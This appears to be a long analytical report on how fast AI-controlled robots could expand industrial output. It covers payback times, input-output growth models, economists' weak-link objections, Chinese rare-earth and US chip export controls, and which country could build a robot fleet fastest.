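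The other method is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours.
3. With excellent AI control, it also does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year.
4. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, and gets six weeks.

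However, a fleet of robots couldn't double that fast. A robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the fleet has to double in one year, the robots must cover the cost of a whole new factory in that year, which makes this part of the cost ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then cut it to about a year, because AI could take over the design and management work that may account for half the cost of a robot.

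Payback time also depends on wages, which don't affect how fast robots can make more robots. At the 80,000 yuan a year that Guotai Securities assumes for a Chinese worker, a $30,000 robot that replaced four workers would pay for itself in seven or eight months. In America, the same robot would take six weeks. Payback time is therefore a better measure of how much investors would want robots than of how fast robots could multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if payback times were anywhere near this short, outside investment would surge. The number of robots could then grow faster than their own earnings could fund, limited by how fast factories could build them.

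A doubling time of one or two years has some precedent. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. Growth might also speed up with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

### How fast could machines make more machines?

Neither estimate covers the power stations, mines and railways that factories depend on. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them by using input-output tables.

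The tables list what each industry needs to make its products, and rely on a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every five years. The entry for aluminium, for example, records how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of metal. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

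Binder uses the tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, to calculate the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how it works:

1. A machine works has 100 machines. They make 100 new machines a year, which takes 40 tonnes of steel.
2. A steelworks needs another 20 machines to make the steel.
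3. So 120 machines produce 100 more each year, a growth rate of 83 percent.
4. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year, 12 of the new ones are replacements. That leaves 88, and the rate falls to 73 percent.

The economy reaches this rate only if it has five machines in the machine works for every one in the steelworks. With any other mix, some machines would stand idle.

For 398 industries, the same calculation is the matrix equation x = Ax + Dx + gKx. Here x lists each industry's output, A gives the materials it uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output. The von Neumann rate is the value of g for which the two sides are equal and every industry's output is positive.

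*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if labour were free, the American economy could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in about 14 months. The rate falls to 0.56 once the economy also has to build the robots and computers that replace people. At that rate, the economy grows 75 percent in a year and doubles in about 15 months.

The difference is small because a robot replaces so much labour. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four people who would each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about ten cents' worth of robot. Computing is even cheaper on Binder's central estimate, though the estimates he uses for the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent, compared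 with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery.

If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall to 0.33 and the doubling time would rise by ten months, to about 25 months. That is a big difference, although Binder writes in a later essay that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly.

The expensive case is also closer to today's robots. UBTECH's full-sized humanoids cost about $114,000 and work at half a person's speed at best, so a given amount of work costs nearly eight times as much as with Binder's robot. China's cheap manufacturing could therefore speed up growth considerably by bringing the price of capable robots down to around $30,000, but cuts below that would have little effect on growth.

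The model can't show a shortage of a single part, such as the lack of reducers that Epoch AI expects to limit output early on. Binder builds his hypothetical robot industry from averages of machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment makers.

### What slows growth more than robots

The table shows how the doubling time changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds more costs and delays. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

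| Included in the model | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption | 36 months | 26 months |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference. The last row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against having more later, and reinvest roughly half of output. This is a guess about behaviour, and Americans currently consume about four-fifths of output. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second after two years.

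Saving could also rise because automation moves income from workers to owners. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites evidence that people who live mostly on wages save less than those who live mostly on income from capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where machines generate enough saving to pay for further automation. Until then, automation depends partly on money from other sources.

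Most of the output would be machines, which companies and governments would buy to make more machines or to keep up with their rivals. This demand is a reply to the common objection that nobody would want so many goods. People's consumption could also grow very fast. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if the economy reinvested half its output.

Energy is the tightest physical limit. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18 with plants running day and night, while switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17. The solar figure is probably optimistic because four hours of storage won't last through a night.

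*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how long different industries take to produce enough to replace their own capital, counting everything their suppliers need too. Solar electricity takes about 1.6 years, machine tools about four weeks and computing about ten days. In a version of the model that uses fossil fuels and leaves out offices and other things only human staff need, free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5. Machine tools and steel would then become the main constraints.

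Better technology might greatly loosen the energy limit. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder estimates that a lightweight system designed to last one year could generate enough energy in about ten days to match what was used to build it, its storage and 1,000 km of power lines. This system would need a new type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

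Running out of metal ores looks much less serious. Copper miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, compared with 2 percent in 1900, and Binder expects copper mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper after a few doublings of the economy. But mining is such a small industry that this and similar changes for other metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

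Trammell and Korinek show how scarce natural resources could eventually limit growth. If resources account for 5 percent of the value of production and their supply can't grow, an automated economy's long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year, much slower than Binder's estimates but far faster than any large economy grows today.

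Construction delays also matter more when the economy is growing fast, because materials in a half-built factory could have been producing something elsewhere. On average, materials wait about half the construction time, since builders use some on the first day and others just before the end. The table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the average wait for buildings were two years instead, and nothing else caused delays, the doubling time with plants running day and night would rise from 11 months to 17.

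All these figures assume that factories keep using the methods of 2017, which suit human workers. Automated factories wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a 30-year lifespan is worth little in an economy that doubles every year or two. Some older methods might come back, because a steel mill of 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage once labour was cheap. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is unsure how much some of them would help.

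### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that has already moved most of its resources into heavy industry. In America, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output to about 17 percent, and metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent. Binder therefore also models the transition, assuming that existing consumption never falls.

Machinery and metals output doubles within months because these industries start small and other industries can quickly buy more from them. Electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years utilities, mostly electricity, take to reach each level of output, not counting construction delays.

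| Scenario | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots paid for, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots paid for, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If robots were free, the first doubling would come a little over two months sooner, compared with nearly two years sooner if plants ran day and night. Realistic construction delays would raise the fastest estimate from 2.4 years to about four.

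In the day-and-night scenario, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to over 20 million after about four years, and to hundreds of millions after eight. That seems possible but hard to achieve. If production kept growing for another year at the rates implied by Epoch AI's plausible range, factories would have built about 13 to 28 million humanoids within four years of a jump in demand. Epoch's cautious range would give only 4 to 8 million.

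A shortage of robots would matter less than it seems, because people could keep their current jobs while robots staffed the new factories. If one robot did the work of four people, about three million robots would add as much labour as American manufacturers use now. Doubling China's industrial labour would take nearly 30 million. Both numbers would double if robots still worked at half a person's speed. So robot supply could limit China's growth for several years but would have little effect later.

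### How long would the first doubling take?

A simple formula gives the time until a new automated industry produces as much as the whole existing economy. Suppose that investors put a fixed share f of the old economy's output, Y, into automated factories each year, and that those factories reinvest everything they make. Their capital, K, then grows according to:

dK/dt = gK + fY

If K starts at zero, after t years it is (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). The economy has doubled once K equals kY, where k is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. Solving for t gives:

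t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

The United States invests about 13 percent of its output in buildings, equipment and housing, so f is 0.13. With g at 0.56 and a round figure of 3 for k, gk/f is 12.9. The natural logarithm of 1 + gk/f is then 2.63, and dividing that by g gives 4.7 years.

| Illustration | Growth rate (g) | Share invested (f) | First doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| America | 0.56 | 13% | 4.7 years |
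| America, free labour | 0.61 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| America, robots and computing ten times dearer | 0.33 | 13% | 6.5 years |
| America, plants run day and night | 0.79 | 13% | 3.7 years |
| China, with an assumed higher share | 0.56 | 30% | 3.4 years |
| A small group of investors | 0.56 | 0.1% | 13.3 years |

The China row is only an illustration. Its 30 percent is an assumption, though China does invest a much larger share of its output than America does. China may also need more capital for each unit of output, and with k at 4, its first doubling would take 3.8 years.

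Based on the figures in the table, China would finish its first doubling 1.3 years before America. Each later doubling takes about that long, so China's higher investment would put it roughly one doubling ahead.

The 13 percent is close to the most that America could divert without cutting consumption. Some of that investment replaces worn-out roads, machines and houses, so diverting all of it would slowly run down the old economy. If America diverted 5 percent instead, the first doubling would take 6.3 years.

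American growth rates may also not apply to China. Binder found similar rates for most of the 18 rich countries he checked, but no reliable Chinese data. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher, because its industry relies more on labour and less on machinery. The transition should be quicker in China too, since it already makes far more steel and machinery than America. So the American tables probably understate how fast China could grow, though a calculation for China would be better.

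### Why economists expect much slower growth

Most economists' forecasts are far below these figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year.

The economists gave a 14 percent chance that 2030 would most resemble a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's description of it, robots can do every task in autonomous factories. Even in this scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent by 2030 and 3.5 percent by 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent.

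Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth are predictions that full automation won't happen. That is hard to reconcile with the survey, whose rapid scenario includes fully capable factory robots. The economists may have thought that companies would take years to use them, but this hardly explains the forecast for 2050. Part of the gap could arise because GDP values goods at their prices. Goods made by machines would become very cheap, so physical output could grow much faster than GDP. Even so, some of the economists probably didn't think through what would follow if factories could make the robots that staff them.

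*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a more careful case for slow growth. It treats the economy as a chain of tasks that depend on one another. If machines did every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still depend on how much people could do of the last task, which the paper calls a "weak link". If automation continues as it has in the past, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

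Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. The timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 percent because automation could come earlier than they assume.

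Binder answers that the economy could still grow a lot if a few tasks continued to need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every 15 months, that would take more than five years. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, output could grow only fivefold, which would take about three years.

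This is a good answer if most workers can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. Many former office workers may be unable or unwilling to do jobs like repairing old power stations or climbing telephone poles, even with AI guidance. But output could still grow tenfold if only half the workforce moved to the remaining tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth won't speed up until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. Automating all but one in 20 tasks might well meet that condition.

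*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* proves a stricter version of the objection. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price, human labour remains necessary however much computing the world has. This result applies to the very long run, and an economy could grow many times over before it mattered.

Weak links also matter less for making machines than for services such as childcare. Trammell and Korinek show that machines can multiply rapidly as long as they can replace labour in making other machines, even if consumption still depends on human workers. Jones and Tonetti could then be right that living standards would rise slowly, and Binder could still be right about the output of steel and robots.

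### Would governments allow it?

Governments could slow growth by restricting where robots work or refusing permission to build. Binder's fastest scenarios assume that approvals take no time, which is unrealistic for power lines and mines near homes.

Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States refused to automate and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This assumes that a country going ahead alone could get the chips and parts it needed. At most, it shows that a permanent ban would be hard to keep up, but it gives little idea of how long the delay might be. One reader, introducing an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), similarly objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little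 indication of how likely it is.

A long delay would become harder to justify once a rival had started. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years after an equally large rival will produce a quarter as much.

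## What do China and its rivals need from each other to build and run robots?

To build robots in large numbers, China's rivals would need its rare-earth magnets, batteries and cheap components. China depends on other countries for advanced AI chips, the machines that make those chips, and some precision parts. Many foreign robot factories could stop production if they lost access to Chinese magnets and their stocks ran out. China could still build robots without foreign chips, but the loss could limit how many robots run at once and how capable they are.

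### Who makes the parts

According to MERICS, China has 63 percent of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid components. This is a share of companies, not of output, so it doesn't show which parts would be hard to replace. The table gives a better idea of which parts those are.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | Make motors strong for their weight | China, almost entirely |
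| Motors | Drive the joints | Japan is most competitive, then China and Europe |
| Reducers | Turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement | Japan leads; Chinese makers are catching up |
| Precision screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of special ball screws |
| Bearings | Let joints turn smoothly | Plentiful worldwide; Schaeffler and NSK are major makers |
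| Force and torque sensors | Measure how hard a joint or hand pushes | Japan is most competitive, then China and Europe |
| Batteries | Power the robot | China dominates |
| Onboard computer | Runs the control software | Mostly Nvidia, even in Chinese robots |

The rankings for motors and sensors are rough. They come from a Chinese organisation, ZY&YR Innovation Hub, which graded each country on key components as a group. Japan got an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States got an A in computing, communication modules and robot hands.

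Japan's lead in reducers is large but shrinking. Harmonic Drive Systems can make about three times as many strain wave reducers as China's two largest suppliers to robot makers combined. But Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese makers accept lower profits and invest aggressively. They also work in the same industrial districts as the robot makers, so they can improve a part much faster than a supplier in another country.

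China's electric car industry supplies many of the other parts. For example, GAC's GoMate humanoid uses a battery derived from electric cars, and XPeng's Iron uses sensors and software the company developed for self-driving.

Among the parts in the table, the onboard computer is China's weakest point. Most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products in some way, and UBTECH, AgiBot, Galbot and Unitree were among the first to receive its latest robot computer, Jetson Thor. American export controls have so far mainly covered data-centre chips rather than the smaller ones used in robots, though MERICS thinks that could change as the smaller chips become more powerful.

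Chinese makers could probably manage without Nvidia's computers, at least in simpler robots. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes Unitree's small G1 as having no American components. Unitree also uses Nvidia hardware, which is consistent with this description because a company can put a Chinese processor in its basic robot and offer Nvidia's in more expensive versions.

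### Magnets and export controls

In most robot motors, copper coils surround a rotor that carries permanent magnets. An electric current makes each coil a temporary magnet, which pulls on the rotor's magnets. A controller switches the coils on and off in sequence, so the pull stays ahead of the rotor and keeps it turning. Stronger magnets give more turning force for the same current. To produce the same force, a motor with weaker magnets has to be bigger or use more current, which heats it up.

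The strongest permanent magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium, one of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Makers usually add a little dysprosium or terbium, two other rare earths, so that the magnet keeps its strength when it gets hot. Heat is a problem in robot joints because they are cramped and often work hard at low speed. Weight also adds up in a humanoid, since a heavier motor in the elbow requires a stronger one in the shoulder, and both require a bigger battery.

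China refines nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a separate licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including these two. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that this rule is still in force. China can therefore supply a foreign car maker while refusing a robot maker, or take a long time to approve sales to either.

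In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing technology, and goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence to cross any border if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 percent of its materials. Nearly every magnet would have met that threshold. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce this everywhere, but China could still target particular companies.

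China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade deal with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause doesn't affect the April licences, so robot makers could still have trouble getting magnets even if the talks go well.

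A third set of controls could affect the factories that make robot parts. China has paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States until 27 January, though sales to American military users remain illegal, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Superhard materials include industrial diamond, which factories use to grind and cut hard metal.

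Other countries can't quickly replace China's supply of rare earths. The International Energy Agency, which Rhodium Group cites, estimates that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop. A mine started today would open around the end of 2034, about seven years after the demand shock that Epoch AI imagines for the end of 2027. Refineries and magnet factories would have to expand too.

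In an emergency, governments could give robot makers priority over other buyers of magnets. Electric cars, phones and many other products use the same kind, and today's humanoids need only a tiny part of the supply. Priority would help with the first few hundred thousand robots, but less with the first ten million. Designers could also use weaker magnets in fixed arms and wheeled robots, where extra weight matters less than in a robot that has to balance on two legs.

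### What robots cost without Chinese parts

SemiAnalysis estimates that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. The arm is modelled on the UR5e, which is small and can work next to people. If the same ratio applied to humanoids, one that cost $30,000 to build in China would cost about $66,000 in the United States.

A humanoid with no Chinese parts would probably cost more than that. SemiAnalysis found that even components labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, and that no alternative could be scaled up. A humanoid also has many more motors and reducers than an arm, so expensive parts would raise its price more.

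Still, a $66,000 robot would be affordable if it could do most physical work. By Binder's payback calculation, it would pay for itself in 13 weeks instead of six. The higher price would also have little effect on how fast an automated economy grows. In Binder's model, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time by ten months, so a little more than doubling the price of robots alone would probably add a month or two.

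Missing parts are therefore a bigger problem for China's rivals than higher prices. A company can pay twice as much for a motor, but it can't finish the robot if nobody will sell it the magnets.

### What China buys from Japan and Europe

China's dependence on foreign precision parts is clearest in ball screws, which push a joint in a straight line by rolling small balls along a threaded rod. Tiny errors in the thread make the movement uneven. MERICS reports that Schaeffler, THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning.

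If these suppliers stopped selling to China, its robot makers could use less precise Chinese screws, or design robots with only rotating joints, which need no screws. These robots might be worse at fine work, which is already difficult for Chinese humanoids. MERICS gives cable assembly and inserting small parts as examples.

China also imports high-end machine tools, which cut and grind metal parts. These tools must be accurate because a grinding machine's errors carry over to every gear or screw it makes. China would therefore benefit most from foreign machine tools during a rapid expansion, when suppliers need many new machines that all work to the same tolerances.

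Cutting off machine tools would take effect more slowly than cutting off magnets. Every new robot needs its own magnets, so a factory has to stop when its supply runs out. A grinding machine that China already owns can keep working for years, so an embargo on machine tools would mostly slow the growth of Chinese production and give Chinese toolmakers time to improve.

Japanese and European suppliers could lose sales too. China is the largest market for robot parts, and its government supports local replacements for high-end components. Rhodium Group warns that this could shut foreign suppliers out. An embargo would protect China's rivals from depending on Chinese robots, but it would also push Chinese customers towards local suppliers even faster.

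### AI chips: American controls and Chinese output

The United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It relaxed the rules for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales to approved customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the American government. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications case by case.

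Few of these chips have arrived, partly because China restricts imports to encourage its own chip industry. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved large-scale imports.

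Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. A new American rule aims to stop the renting by restricting chip exports to data centres that provide a lot of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). In December, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

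China's own chip industry is growing but can't meet demand. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will launch two new Ascend chips in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip for training AI models will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, but that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of China's AI chip market. Their share would rise whenever imports fell, so it could get that high even during a severe shortage.

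Rhodium Group estimates that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. For the low figure, it assumes that Huawei gets a quarter of China's most advanced production lines and that many chips are faulty. For the high figure, it assumes that Huawei gets half of the lines and that half of the chips work. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more advanced Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

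A shortage of memory may limit China's production of AI chips more than a shortage of processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, to supply data fast enough. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 percent of this memory, and America's Micron makes the rest. American rules ban its sale to China. The Chinese company CXMT aimed to begin mass-producing it in 2026. Until CXMT succeeds, Huawei could have millions of processors but too little memory to turn them into finished AI chips.

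China also relies on foreign chip-making equipment, which accounts for about three-quarters of the Chinese market. Export controls on the best machines make it hard for China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, to advance beyond the 7-nanometre generation, while Taiwan's TSMC is moving most of its advanced production to 2 nanometres and below. Sales at China's top five equipment makers have risen 36 percent a year since mid-2024.

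The United States could go further by stopping foreign companies from repairing the chipmaking machines China already has. The MATCH Act, a bill Congress has considered adding to the annual defence budget, would press the Netherlands and Japan to ban servicing and spare parts for many of them. Machines would gradually fail, putting even China's current chip output at risk. China could retaliate by withholding magnets and metals the equipment makers need.

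Robots also contain many simple chips for jobs like controlling motors and reading sensors. Rhodium Group estimates that a humanoid might use about 1,000, so ten million humanoids would need about ten billion. China can make these chips without the most advanced equipment. It produced 40 percent of the world's older types of chip in 2025, up from about 17 percent in 2015, and could have half of the world's capacity to make them by 2030. China's rivals therefore risk becoming dependent on it for these chips.

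### How much computing would a robot fleet need?

Binder assumes that a robot needs about one petaFLOP/s, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, to match a human worker. An eight-chip Nvidia server provides about 30 petaFLOP/s. For ten million robots running at the same time:

1. The robots need 10 million petaFLOP/s.
2. At 30 petaFLOP/s each, that takes about 333,000 servers.
3. With eight chips in each server, that's about 2.7 million chips.

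The data centres would cost about $142 billion, at $425,000 for each server with its share of the building, cooling and networking. Ten million robot bodies at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion. The servers would use about 4 gigawatts of electricity, which China should be able to supply. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 to match the computing output of 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres, even with less efficient Chinese chips.

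China would find the chips much harder to supply. If an Ascend chip does half as much work as one of the Nvidia chips in Binder's server, China would need 5.3 million Ascends for its ten million robots. That is nearly all it could make in 2027 in Rhodium Group's best case, or more than four years' output in the worst case. Chatbots, AI research and every other use would compete for the same chips. The H200s held in Hong Kong could run about two million robots.

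But all these figures depend on the one petaFLOP/s estimate, which could be badly wrong. It comes from a 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If Binder's figure is in the middle of that range, the number of chips for ten million robots varies like this:

| Computing per robot | Nvidia chips | Ascend chips, at half the speed | Compared with China's best case for 2027 |
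|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 petaFLOP/s | 27,000 | 53,000 | 1 percent of a year's output |
| 1 petaFLOP/s | 2.7 million | 5.3 million | 90 percent of a year's output |
| 100 petaFLOP/s | 270 million | 530 million | 90 years' output |

Chips hardly matter in the top row, but in the bottom row no country, including the United States, could have a large fleet of robots with human-level intelligence.

Narrow factory work probably belongs near the top of the table. Suppose a robot's model has seven billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and processes 300 tokens (small pieces of image or text) ten times a second. Each token takes about two calculations per parameter, so the model needs 42 trillion calculations a second, or about 0.04 petaFLOP/s. Ten million such robots would need about 110,000 of Binder's Nvidia chips. The real number would be higher because real systems waste some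 of a chip's capacity, but China could still supply enough computing power.

Robots could also do some of this computing themselves, especially the fast control of balance and grip. But MERICS notes that Nvidia's robot computers have relatively little memory bandwidth, which makes it harder to run large models on them.

A shortage of AI chips is therefore unlikely to stop China from using millions of robots for simple, repetitive jobs, but more likely to stop it from giving each one an AI that could handle any job in the factory.

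### Could chip-making limit growth?

One reader of the first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital every year. Chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. The reader also noted that chips might soon limit AI itself, even before robots need them.

Binder replied that this confuses how fast today's economy could start growing with how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries. In the second case, chips make up only a small part of the capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. An economy could make up for the slow construction of chip factories by building more of them at the same time.

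Binder also doubted that chips would delay the transition from today's economy, but admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail. His input-output tables combine advanced chip-making with other kinds of production, which could hide a chip shortage. Another reader made the related point that older chips might be fairly easy to produce in much larger numbers, while the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns might not be.

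The first reader doubted that more money could speed up such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit around the fourth doubling, if not at the first. This seems about right if each robot needs one petaFLOP/s. The first ten million robots would need 2.7 million chips, less than half the Blackwells that Nvidia shipped in a year. A billion robots would need about 270 million, or 44 times Nvidia's yearly shipments. Chip production would have to double five or six times to make that many in one year.

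Better software could delay the point at which a shortage of chips limits the number of robots. If robot software improved as fast as Forethought thinks AI algorithms do, a fleet could double every year without needing more chips. Binder similarly thinks that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, growth could slow a lot, but falling costs would soon end the slowdown.

China would reach the limit on chips sooner than the United States and its allies because it starts with less capacity to make advanced ones. TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much advanced capacity as Huawei and SMIC, and China can't buy the machines that would let it catch up quickly. For at least a few years, a shortage of chips could limit China's automated growth more than a shortage of robot bodies.

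### American and Chinese robot models

American companies probably still make the best general robot foundation models, but their lead looks smaller than it did in early 2026. At that time, MERICS found that Chinese teams were making progress on particular tasks but lacked general models. Google DeepMind, which had invented the vision-language-action approach, was still among the leaders with Gemini Robotics. Nvidia had GR00T, and Figure had Helix. In China, AgiBot's GO-1 wasn't a full vision-language-action model, and Galbot used separate models for grasping, moving around and working in shops.

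Since then, Xiaomi's record score on RoboCasa365 has shown that a Chinese company can compete on at least one public test, though American companies may have better models they haven't entered.

Chip controls probably hold back China's robot models less than its language models. Robot models need so much less computing to train that even a country short of chips can train them. Data is scarcer than computing, and China has an advantage there because it has more humanoids than its rivals and because large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups.

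American computing power would matter more if general AI systems learned to control robots, as Binder expects. Rhodium Group cites an estimate that the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15 percent. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed close behind, partly through better algorithms and partly by copying the outputs of American models.

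Open-weight models make it harder for any country to keep robot-control AI to itself. Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, such as OpenVLA from researchers at Stanford, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A factory that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer's government later bans exports. A country without a leading AI company could therefore run Chinese robots on an American model, or American robots on a Chinese model.

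A company still has to fine-tune an open model for its own robots and tasks. MERICS points out that robot makers have few common standards for hardware or software, which makes it hard to share training data. A model trained on one robot's hand may do badly with a different hand, even if the task is to pick up the same part.

Open models would make the ability to control robots much more widely available if they could learn new robot bodies and tasks with little extra data. Chinese companies already publish general models close to the frontier, though governments might stop this. Rhodium Group thinks fear of AI-driven cyberattacks is pushing the United States and China towards restricting access to their most powerful models. If both did so, other countries could still buy the robots but might have to control them with less capable AI.

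## Which country could build a large robot fleet fastest?

If good robot control became available everywhere at once, China could build a large robot fleet faster than any other country, and would probably stay ahead into the 2030s. The United States would have its best chance if its companies got good robot control about two years before China did and let factories in Japan, South Korea and Germany use it. If trade between the two sides stopped, China would probably lead for the first few years, but shortages of chips and iron ore would make its lead less secure.

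### The industry behind the fleet

The table gives approximate output in 2025. The machine-tool figures are the least certain because countries define that industry differently.

| | China | United States | Japan | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 960 | 82 | 81 | 62 | 34 |
| Motor vehicles (millions) | 34.5 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 10,500 | 4,400 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |
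| Machine tools ($ billion) | 28 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 11 |

China's lead is largest in steel, where it makes nearly 12 times as much as the United States. A property slump has cut demand at home, so its mills have steel to spare. They exported more than 100 million tonnes in 2025, more than the entire US output.

Vehicle output is probably a better guide to robot production, since car plants and their suppliers could switch to making robots. China makes about 3.5 times as many vehicles as the United States, but only a third more than the other four countries combined.

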